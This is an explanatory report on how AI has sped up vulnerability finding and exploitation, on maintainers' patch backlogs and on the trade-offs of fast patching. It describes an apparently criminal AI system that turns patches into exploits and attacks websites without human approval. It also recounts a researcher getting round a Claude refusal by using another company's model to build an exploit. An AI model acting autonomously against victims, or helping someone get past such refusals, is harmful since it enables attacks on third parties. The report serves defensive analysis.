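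Several security companies publish figures on time to exploitation, and the most quoted comes from Mandiant. Mandiant measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation, and counts exploitation before the patch as negative time. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* gives Mandiant's averages as 63 days for 2018 to 2019 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. The average fell to 32 days for 2021 to 2022 and five days for 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025.

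A negative average can't measure how fast anyone turns a patch into an attack, because that work can't begin until the patch exists. Suppose attackers exploit seven vulnerabilities 16 days before the patch and three others 14 days after it. The average is −7 days, but the three attacks that could have started from a patch each took two weeks. These proportions roughly match Mandiant's analysis of 2023, in which attackers had used 97 of the 138 vulnerabilities before a patch was available.

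Most of the fall also happened before language models could do this kind of work. The average had fallen to five days by 2023, and Anthropic's newest model as of November 2025 could produce proofs of concept for only two of the 18 Firefox patches. Kutscher, a vice-president at Mandiant, writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

Patches still matter for vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's SharePoint server software. At least two groups exploited it before there was a patch, and three more did so afterwards. Installing the patch promptly could have stopped the later three.

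VulnCheck measures the time from the publication of a vulnerability's CVE entry to the earliest evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that the publication date approximates when defenders learn about the vulnerability. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. It also reports that, of the 495 vulnerabilities newly added to VulnCheck's list of exploited ones, attackers had used 23% on or before the day the CVE entry was published, down from 29% in 2025.

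The figures of 80 days and −7 days are compatible because VulnCheck's list includes old vulnerabilities that nobody had been seen to exploit before, which raise its median. In 148 of the 495 cases, more than a year had passed since publication.

The cases most like Anthropic's experiment are those in which exploitation began between one and 31 days after publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 75 of these among the 495 cases from the first half of 2026, or 15%, compared with 80 among 884, or 9%, in all of 2025. That is almost twice the 2025 pace, as one would expect if attackers had become quicker at working from patches.

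Garrity draws a calmer conclusion, calling AI's abilities in this area "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and its effect so far "real but modest". When he added the vulnerabilities exploited on or before publication, the total for the first 31 days was roughly 200, similar to the comparable groups from 2024 and 2025. Both readings fit the data, because attackers exploited about as many vulnerabilities in the first month as before, but more of those attacks began after publication, when faster patching could have prevented them.

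The publication date is also becoming a less reliable starting point. According to Willison (2026), Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says that the code-hosting site GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. Craig-Wood releases his patches without waiting for the numbers. An attack on one of these flaws ten days after its patch was released would be recorded in VulnCheck's data as occurring before publication.

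Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* instead measures the time until the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a vulnerability to its list of exploited ones. The median fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. CISA's list is much more selective than VulnCheck's. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 vulnerabilities against machines it had deliberately left open, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

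According to the security company Tenable, the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches shows that organisations were taking longer to patch vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. If so, users have been taking longer to install patches while attackers have been taking less time to turn them into attacks, and both changes have lengthened the period in which users are exposed.

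### Are attackers as fast as the laboratory?

Attackers have exploited at least one vulnerability on a large scale within days of its disclosure. In late August 2026, attackers used two previously unknown vulnerabilities in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise was already tracking an attack campaign, so a company that needed a week to install the patch would have been too late. The campaign went on to hit hundreds of organisations, and language models had probably helped to write its exploits.

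The month before, attackers had begun exploiting a vulnerability in WordPress shortly after a security company announced it. WordPress runs a large share of the world's websites. In *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, Ullrich (2026) told anyone running it to stop reading and check their site. He doesn't say the attackers used AI, and they may not have needed it, because criminals were quick to attack popular website software long before 2026.

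In November Google described a system that works much like the June experiment, but against real targets. Its analysts found the system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server that the attackers had left exposed. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch, works out what the change reveals, then writes an exploit and runs it without human approval. The same server held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French websites, so at least some of the attacks had succeeded. Two months earlier Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

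Neither Otto nor Riley reports how long exploit_agent took to turn a patch into an attack. The agent targeted web applications, which are often easier to exploit than a browser or the Windows kernel. Google found that such systems leave many traces because nobody restrains them, which makes them easier to detect for now.

An exploit released soon after a patch may not work. After the developers of the programming language PHP patched two vulnerabilities on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did nothing, and AI had probably written many of them.

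Attackers leave most vulnerabilities alone. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities was 1.4% of the number published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Cisco Talos (2026), the research arm of a network equipment company, found a similar pattern. Published vulnerabilities rose 49% in a year, while known exploited ones rose 13%. If writing exploits had been the only limit on attackers, cheaper exploits should have raised these shares. Attackers are probably still limited by the other steps of an attack and by the number of targets worth attacking. But the VulnCheck figures stop at the end of June, before GLM-5.3 and exploit_agent, and exploitation is often discovered months after it begins.

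Organisations can't safely rely on these averages, because they don't know which patch attackers will choose. Waiting a week to patch software that anyone on the internet can reach is now risky, though the same delay may still be fine for a program on an isolated machine.

### When a rumour is enough

Software may be exposed even before a patch is finished. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, described such a case in August. About ten minutes after the developers of an OCaml project shared a security patch for discussion, his website received requests that tested for the same kind of mistake. Willison quotes him as saying that such requests normally took a few days to arrive, and that releasing a patch within a week or two had been reasonable.

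Madhavapeddy then tried to find the exploit himself. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as writing that his own agents found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He wrote that he could have been exploiting the vulnerability well before the public patch.

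The ten minutes are the weaker evidence in this account, because automated programs constantly test websites for common mistakes and these requests may have arrived by coincidence. His own experiment is stronger evidence, but it is a single success by someone who knew the vulnerability was real. An agent following a false or vaguer rumour might waste a lot of time.

Project Zero already assumes that attackers exploit a patch as soon as it is public. If a rough description is often enough to build an attack, attackers could start even earlier on open-source projects, because developers normally discuss a change in public before they accept it. To prevent this, they would have to keep the discussion private, and fewer people could then check the patch.

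## Why are vulnerabilities reported faster than they are patched?

As far as Anthropic knew, by 2 November 2026 maintainers had patched only about 12% of the vulnerabilities it had reported to open-source projects. Users can't protect themselves from the rest by installing updates sooner, because there is no update to install.

### Anthropic's public count

Anthropic publishes the counts on a dashboard that tracks findings from when Claude first flags a possible vulnerability to when a patch is released. The table shows the November figures alongside those Anthropic gave on 22 May, when the dashboard was new.

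| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
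| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Findings pile up in three places. The first is review, because Claude produces candidates much faster than people can check them. By November, the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest because they prioritized critical and high-severity findings.

Confirmed findings then wait to be reported. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 had gone to maintainers by November. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates, but Anthropic says that many are real and that it lacks the capacity to report them. Part of the delay is therefore at Anthropic.

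The rest of the delay occurs after the reports reach the software projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports, down from 91% in May, and 4,458 had no known patch.

The 12% makes maintainers look slower than they are, partly because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in November. A large share of the reports had therefore probably gone out in the previous two or three months.

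Many of the older reports had not been patched either. The 1,596 from May were more than five months old by November, and even if all 629 patches were for these reports, 967 would still have been unpatched. The real number may be lower, because Anthropic has since withdrawn some findings and removed duplicates. But in mid-November Anthropic said some high- and critical-severity reports had passed its 90-day deadline without being published, and gave those projects another 30 days.

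Nearly two thirds of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives, which don't need a patch. Anthropic also misses some patches, since maintainers can fix a vulnerability without announcing it.

VulnCheck compared the 217 ledger entries it found marked as fixed with all 37,966 candidates and called the result "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because maintainers can't patch candidates that nobody has reported to them. The 217 also looks too low, since VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic's work.

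Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as two of the company's own findings that turned out to be the same bug. The ledger lists roughly 1,650 duplicates, and Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers before noticing the overlap, so it was giving maintainers some of the same work twice. VulnCheck also took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same vulnerabilities first, but under Anthropic's definition they are poor evidence of that.

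### How fast the backlog grew

The backlog on any date is the earlier backlog plus the reports that have arrived since, minus the patches released since. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's total rose by 3,491 reports and 532 patches:

1,499 + 3,491 − 532 = 4,458

The backlog roughly tripled in 164 days. On average, about 149 reports arrived each week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. To stop it from growing, they would have had to patch six to seven times as fast.

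These rates are rough because the May and November counts cover different things. In May the dashboard included only Mythos Preview's findings, and Anthropic sent unreviewed findings only to maintainers who asked for them. By November the dashboard also included findings from other Claude models, and Anthropic was sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who hadn't asked for them. Some of the increase therefore comes from the broader count.

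The calculation also counts every report as needing a patch. If a third of the 3,225 unreviewed reports were false, duplicates or not worth fixing, the November backlog would have been about 3,400, still more than twice May's.

Maintainers sped up, doubling the share of reported vulnerabilities with a patch from 6% to 12% between the two dates, but the number of reports rose so much that the backlog still grew.

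### Why patching is slow

In June, Schneier (2026) called the small number of patches "weird" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. Schneier also wrote that there was something fishy about the data and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the May post that Schneier was discussing, gives three reasons. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, Anthropic was probably unaware of some patches, and Mythos Preview was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". By November the spring reports were more than 90 days old, so the first reason no longer applied to them and the third became more important.

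Several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were very short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches. High- and critical-severity vulnerabilities took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only vulnerabilities already patched by then, so it leaves out the slowest ones.

Six people assess curl's security reports, in a role that *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026) describes as voluntary and unpaid. They have to work out whether each report is correct and whether it describes a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. This takes hours to days per report, and longer for good reports than bad ones, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He adds that "Once confirmed, the fix itself is usually quick".

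For curl, the slow part is mostly triage. Stenberg thinks AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they matter for security. When Mythos Preview scanned curl in the spring, it produced five findings, and the team spent a few hours on them. One was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

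The curl team can't save time by discarding AI reports unread. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that the reports are now typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities because of how someone found them would betray curl's users. Some maintainers also sell support for curl and are contractually obliged to keep it secure.

In other programs, the patch itself can be the hard part. Suppose an image viewer crashes when a file gives the wrong width for a picture. A programmer could add a check at the line that crashes, but the wrong width might do damage elsewhere in the program. Rejecting every file with a wrong width would be safer, but thousands of users may have old pictures that still open despite harmless errors. The programmer has to find where the mistake begins, choose a change that still lets those pictures open, and test it on every system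 the viewer supports.

After a security patch is finished, Stenberg also adapts it to the three older versions that curl maintains for users who can't move to the newest one. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 9 October, 24 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for curl, in a release cycle two weeks shorter than usual. By 5 December, Stenberg was preparing 43 patches for the older versions and 19 security announcements, all for a release four days later.

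Later in October, about ten reports came in a day, and Stenberg spent most of a week sorting, fixing and dismissing them. Curl responded by asking people, from 26 October, to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) called this a survival strategy and wrote that all key maintainers were overloaded. Over 90% of reports in recent years had been below high severity, so the change removed most of the private work. It also let attackers read those reports.

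### Microsoft fell behind too

Microsoft has thousands of paid engineers and also struggled, so lack of pay can't be the whole explanation. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) draws on internal documents and a recording of a Microsoft meeting in mid-May. At the meeting, a manager said that Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them, and that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

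In April alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, and it found even more in the first half of May. The SharePoint team planned to patch the critical bugs first, reach the important ones in August, and then start on about 300 rated moderate. The documents did not cover low-severity bugs. The model also found hundreds of critical or important bugs in other products, such as Teams and Copilot, and most had no patch by mid-May.

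The engineers also treated 31 May as the day when the rest of the world would have caught up with Mythos Preview. If the release of GLM-5.3 marks that point, their date was about three months too early, but a plan that left important bugs until August would still have had little time to spare.

Sorting by severity is sensible when there is too much to patch, but Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that an attacker can combine four low-severity flaws into something serious. Microsoft replied that it has long accounted for such combinations. Its July release gives Nguyen's concern some support. Only seven of the more than 600 bugs it patched were rated low or moderate, and attackers were already exploiting one of those seven.

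The same release shows that Microsoft could work much faster than it had in spring. June's release fixed more than 200 bugs, which experts at the time called a record, and July's was about three times as large. Microsoft said it had invested heavily in people and AI tools for triage, but it wouldn't tell ProPublica how many of the bugs from the May presentation it had patched.

Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the centre handling the company's vulnerability reports had been short of staff for years because patches cost money and, unlike new products, don't generate revenue. If they are right, some of the delay in patching came from how Microsoft chose to assign its engineers.

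### Who kept up?

Mozilla is the clearest example of an open-source developer handling a large number of AI findings. While Anthropic's researchers were still checking and submitting the first of the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 found, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Ben Asher and colleagues write that Mozilla then asked the researchers to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might have nothing to do with security. Most of the fixes went into the next major release, Firefox 148.

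Two versions later, Mozilla found and fixed many more vulnerabilities, 271 in Firefox 150, while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. This figure counts only fixed vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show whether others remained. It is still more than a third of the number that Anthropic's dashboard listed for all open-source projects together by November.

Birchler (2026), in *AI thinks different*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had "found and fixed over 18,000 security issues" in its own systems. Amodei considered the number representative of what AI was finding across the industry. He doesn't say in that passage how serious the issues were or how many remained open, and a "security issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability in a released program. The 18,000 therefore can't be compared directly with the 629.

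In the three weeks after the launch of Claude Security, a later version of Anthropic's code scanner, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, roughly thirty times the average on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to ownership, because a company can change its own code directly, while an open-source fix usually has to go through a private report and a volunteer.

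Mozilla, Anthropic and these customers all had paid staff working on the code they were scanning and the right to change it. Mozilla could also tell the researchers directly which kinds of crash were worth reporting. Anthropic can install fixes on its internal systems itself, without waiting for anyone else to ship or download them.

Microsoft had most of these things, so they are evidently not enough. It also sells many products, some with decades-old code, and customers run much of that software on their own machines. A bad patch for SharePoint could stop work at thousands of organisations and would be harder to undo than a bad patch to an internal tool.

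In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity published by notable organisations in June, around 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview appeared. Vendors usually publish a vulnerability together with its patch, so most of the additional vulnerabilities were probably patched too.

### Better reports and slower reports

Mozilla's engineers said that a small test case, a detailed proof of concept and a candidate patch made Anthropic's reports easy to trust. The test case and proof of concept may matter most. Anton Arapov, who works on the encryption library OpenSSL, said in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) that when a report includes a real exploit, "that's basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can check it right away.

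A suggested patch helps less when writing the patch is the easy part, as it often is for curl. Mozilla wrote its own patches for the vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 found, although Anthropic had offered some. A suggested patch can still show a maintainer where the mistake is.

Anthropic also says that it agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before it sends a project a large number of findings. This prevents Anthropic from swamping a small team, but the vulnerabilities remain unpatched while they wait to be reported. The agreement also doesn't limit reports from others, and Stenberg assumes that if Anthropic hadn't reported its findings, somebody else with a capable model would have.

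### OSS Scanner

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that want more reports. It scans a project's code at intervals and sends Claude's findings to the maintainers with no human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000.

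Anthropic asked penetration testers, who are paid to test systems by attacking them, to check 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. They accepted 85 as ready to report, judged 11 genuine but already known, and rejected one. The result is good, though Anthropic both chose the sample and reported the results.

The scanner did less well on curl. On 5 November, curl's maintainers received one email claiming 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated 44 low and one medium. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that each came with a written report and a way to reproduce it, and many with a suggested patch. Nine days after the email, Stenberg counted five confirmed vulnerabilities and described almost all the rest as "just bugs".

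About 88% of the findings passed in Anthropic's check, compared with 11% at curl. Both figures can be right, because the testers looked at findings that the scanner had rated serious, while curl's maintainers got what was left in one of the most heavily examined programs in the world. The testers also asked whether a finding was real, while the maintainers asked whether it broke a promise that curl makes to its users. Many of the 40 or so findings that didn't pass at curl were real mistakes and may be worth fixing, but someone had to read each one to learn that it wasn't urgent.

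OSS Scanner removes Anthropic's bottleneck by handing triage to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges this and describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with their verified high- and critical-severity reports. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity, which should reduce false alarms. They can also pause it. When another 25 findings arrived in early December, all of low severity, curl set them aside until after its release.

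This is probably a good trade for a well-staffed project, but it would be a poor one for many of the 680 projects on the dashboard, whose maintainers had yet to acknowledge a total of 1,452 reports.

### What money can buy

A rough calculation suggests that the cost of triage is not the main obstacle. If each of the 4,458 outstanding reports took one working day to assess, the work would take about 20 people a year. At an assumed $200,000 per person, it would cost $4 million, the amount Anthropic gave to open-source groups in April. That would be a small expense for the large companies that rely on this software.

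The harder problem is finding people who can do the work. Deciding whether a crash in a library matters, and what a change might break, takes knowledge that often only a few maintainers have. Funding could let those maintainers work full time, which many can't do now, and pay others to learn the code, but neither would produce patches right away. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and triage reports.

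### Can AI write the patches?

The AI-written patches from Sonnet 4.5 and from Kroah-Hartman's Linux experiment were not reliable enough to use without an expert's check. If people are the scarce resource, having AI write patches as well as reports would not by itself remove the shortage.

Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude did much better when it could check its own work with other tools. One tool checks whether the original vulnerability can still be triggered, and another runs the project's tests to check that nothing else has broken. If either check fails, the model revises the patch and tries again. This approach suits projects with thorough tests, which volunteers may not have had time to write.

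A patch that passes both checks can still be inadequate. It can block the one input that the tool tries without fixing the underlying mistake, or break something that the tests don't cover. Ben Asher and colleagues say they can't guarantee that such patches are good enough to merge immediately, and they recommend that maintainers review them as strictly as any contribution from a stranger. The 2,100 patches made with Claude Security show that companies were willing to use AI for this work, but that count doesn't measure how much their developers had to correct or how many patches caused trouble later.

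More people contributed code to curl in 2026 than in any earlier year, many of them for the first time, and Stenberg thinks AI gave many of them the help and confidence they needed. He welcomes this, but in October he wrote that the quality was "not always top notch" and that some contributors didn't seem to understand the changes their AI agents had made. The project now limits each person to two open proposed changes at a time. It uses AI to help review them, and a maintainer still approves every one.

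## Can organisations install patches faster, and what does haste cost?

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 days a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the 13,000 organisations in the data had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of exploited ones, down from 38% the year before. Organisations had the most reason to hurry with these vulnerabilities, because attackers were already using them.

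The data end in October 2025, so Anthropic's warning and the AI findings of 2026 can't explain the slowdown. Verizon blames the growing number of vulnerabilities. The median organisation had 16 from CISA's list to patch, compared with 11 a year earlier, according to CISO Platform, a site for security managers. Over the same period, vulnerabilities (31%) overtook stolen passwords (13%) as the most common way in for attackers, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

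### How long installation takes

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, each about one vulnerability on one machine. Writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability, up from 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no near-term prospect of a patch.

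Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a case to closing it, which seems inconsistent with Verizon's 43. The two figures probably measure different things, because an organisation has fully patched a vulnerability only when it has patched the last machine. A company with 1,000 computers might patch most of them within nine days and still be looking for the last few on day 43, and an attacker may need only one of those.

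Verizon suggested that the records might show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process can go when it depends on people to assess patches and approve changes. Abbasi concludes that extra staff and tools can't close the gap and that organisations need to automate the work. Qualys sells products that do this.

The company's own figures are a little more encouraging. The number of cases rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. If 73% of the earlier cases and 65% of the later ones were closed by day 28, the number closed by then rose from about 216 million to about 343 million, an increase of nearly 60%. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Still, organisations can evidently install more patches than they used to, though they haven't managed to install them sooner. Even well-run programmes leave 60% to 70% of cases open after seven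 days, so an attacker who can turn a patch into an exploit within a day would find most of those machines still vulnerable.

### Why it takes so long

Organisations delay patches partly to test them. A company may run programs that depend on exactly how the old version behaved, and its staff need time to check whether the new one breaks them. Many organisations also allow changes only during a maintenance window, an agreed period when a system may go offline. If the window comes once a month, a patch that is ready the day after has to wait almost a month for the next one.

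Organisations often don't know what software they have, as the October 2026 emergency over the PHP programming language showed. Roughly 70% of websites use PHP, and two vulnerabilities in it let attackers take over a server. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that the people running servers spent the day of the patch working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version, and how to check that it was installed. PHP can be part of a larger product, where its name may not appear anywhere the owner would look.

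Others knew they had PHP but couldn't simply update it, because the project no longer patches version 8.1 or anything older (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). They had to get a patch from another supplier or move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting parts of a website.

Contracts can slow patching too. When a contractor runs an agency's system, the agency may have no right to demand a patch within three days unless the contract provides for it. Changing the contract takes much longer than installing the patch.

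### What shortens the gap

Automatic updates, such as Firefox's, remove most of these steps for ordinary users. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mozilla also now ships the browser's small releases between major versions roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly. If patches arrive evenly over time and each goes into the next small release, the average wait for a release falls from about 15 days to three or four. The change doesn't make anyone restart the browser sooner, and it leaves Mozilla less time to test each release.

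Microsoft can apply some Windows patches without restarting the machine. This removes the wait for a restart, which can last until day 11 on the Windows Autopatch schedule. It should help most with servers, because restarting one interrupts everyone using it. However, a faulty patch also takes effect sooner.

Organisations can also gain time by postponing patches that matter less. Bressers, who had moved to VulnCheck, told Reuters that by mid-November about 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published in 2026 and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is about 1.4%, so an organisation that could identify those vulnerabilities in advance could patch them in days and leave nearly everything else to its normal schedule.

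An organisation can't identify in advance every vulnerability that attackers will exploit, because lists of exploited vulnerabilities include only those already used in attacks. Some organisations try to predict which vulnerabilities attackers will choose. Abbasi found that they patched 63.7 million cases in 2025 before CISA listed the vulnerability, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share they patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

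### Deadlines for US agencies

On 10 June 2026 CISA changed the patching deadlines for US civilian agencies. They previously had 14 days to patch almost any newly listed vulnerability and six months for older ones. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on whether the machine is reachable from outside, whether attackers are known to use the vulnerability, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them total control. CISA said it made the change partly because AI might leave defenders less time between a patch and an attack.

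Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out how the answers combine.

| Deadline | Example of a vulnerability that falls under it |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for signs of a break-in | Attackers already use it, and it gives total control |
| 3 days | No known attacks yet, but an automated attack could take total control of a public machine |
| 14 days | Most other vulnerabilities on CISA's list |
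| 60 days | An automated attack could take partial control of an internal machine |
| Next system upgrade | None of the four conditions applies |

The last row is as important as the first, because letting less urgent patches wait frees people to work on the urgent ones. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, still expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. He doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

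The system also depends on ratings that may be missing. CISA's directive promises three of the four answers for every numbered vulnerability, but Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had rated only 45.8% of them. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells ratings for the others. Without a rating, agency staff have to work out the answers themselves to know which deadline applies.

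The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether agencies can meet them. They don't bind contractors directly, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), expects agencies to write them into contracts. It calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people might mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow. Companies that sell cloud services to the government must adopt matching rules by the same date, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services.

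The PHP emergency came before the new deadlines applied. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported the order on 27 October, which required agencies to address the flaws within eight days of the patch's release. That was quick compared with Verizon's 43 days. But Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the vulnerabilities four days before the patch was available, so even installing it immediately would not have stopped the earliest attackers.

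### Faulty updates

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software that watches computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines had to be repaired by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

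The update contained new rules for detecting attacks, not a patch, but any automatic update could fail in the same way. CrowdStrike sent the rules to all its customers at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions of the program itself. If it had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. An hour's delay adds little risk even if attackers can write an exploit in a day.

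Outages in November 2026 revived the question of how much disruption updates cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes failures between 11 and 17 November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The aviation failure stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.

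Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on the PHP patches, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected. A source confirmed this in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). The agency staggered its employees' arrivals and closed its campus to most of them on the first evening, though the source said classified national security work continued. The network seemed to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

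This outage shows that patching can bring down a network, but it is a poor example of haste. The PHP developers had released the patches on 21 October, 27 days before the network failed, and the NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance".

Microsoft's outage is also weak evidence that slower updates are safer. The company traced it partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it began installing over the summer. Months of use hadn't revealed the defect, and Microsoft didn't say whether the fix was related to security. JPMorgan Chase blamed its outage on a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said patching was causing some short-term disruption, but ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the failures differed "in their causation". Officials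 publicly tied only the NSA's outage to a particular security patch.

In the Reuters report, Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security company A Security, argues more generally against haste. He says emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

A larger number of patches can cause more failures even if nobody hurries. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure would be about 0.6% in a month with 60 fixes and about 11% in a month with 1,200. Senator Mark Warner also pointed to the volume, saying that companies and agencies had to patch many vulnerabilities "often all at once". If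 AI keeps increasing the number of patches, outages could become more common even at organisations that test each patch as carefully as before.

### Malicious updates

An update may also contain an attacker's code. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in official updates from SolarWinds, which makes network management software, to get into customers' networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update, and those who did so promptly were following security advice.

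Open-source packages have the same problem, because an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can release a new version to everyone who uses the package. In September 2025 attackers did this to several widely used JavaScript packages. People noticed and removed the malicious versions within hours, so anyone who waited a day before updating would have avoided them.

Some teams therefore wait several days before adopting a new release, and some tools now enforce the wait. In 2025 the JavaScript package installer pnpm added a setting that blocks any version younger than a chosen age.

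Waiting to install an update protects against malicious code only if somebody discovers the code in the meantime. In early 2024 a back door in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux, went unnoticed for about five weeks, and the SolarWinds attack went undetected for months. If every user waited a week, discovery during that week would depend on the researchers and automated scanners that inspect new releases without using them.

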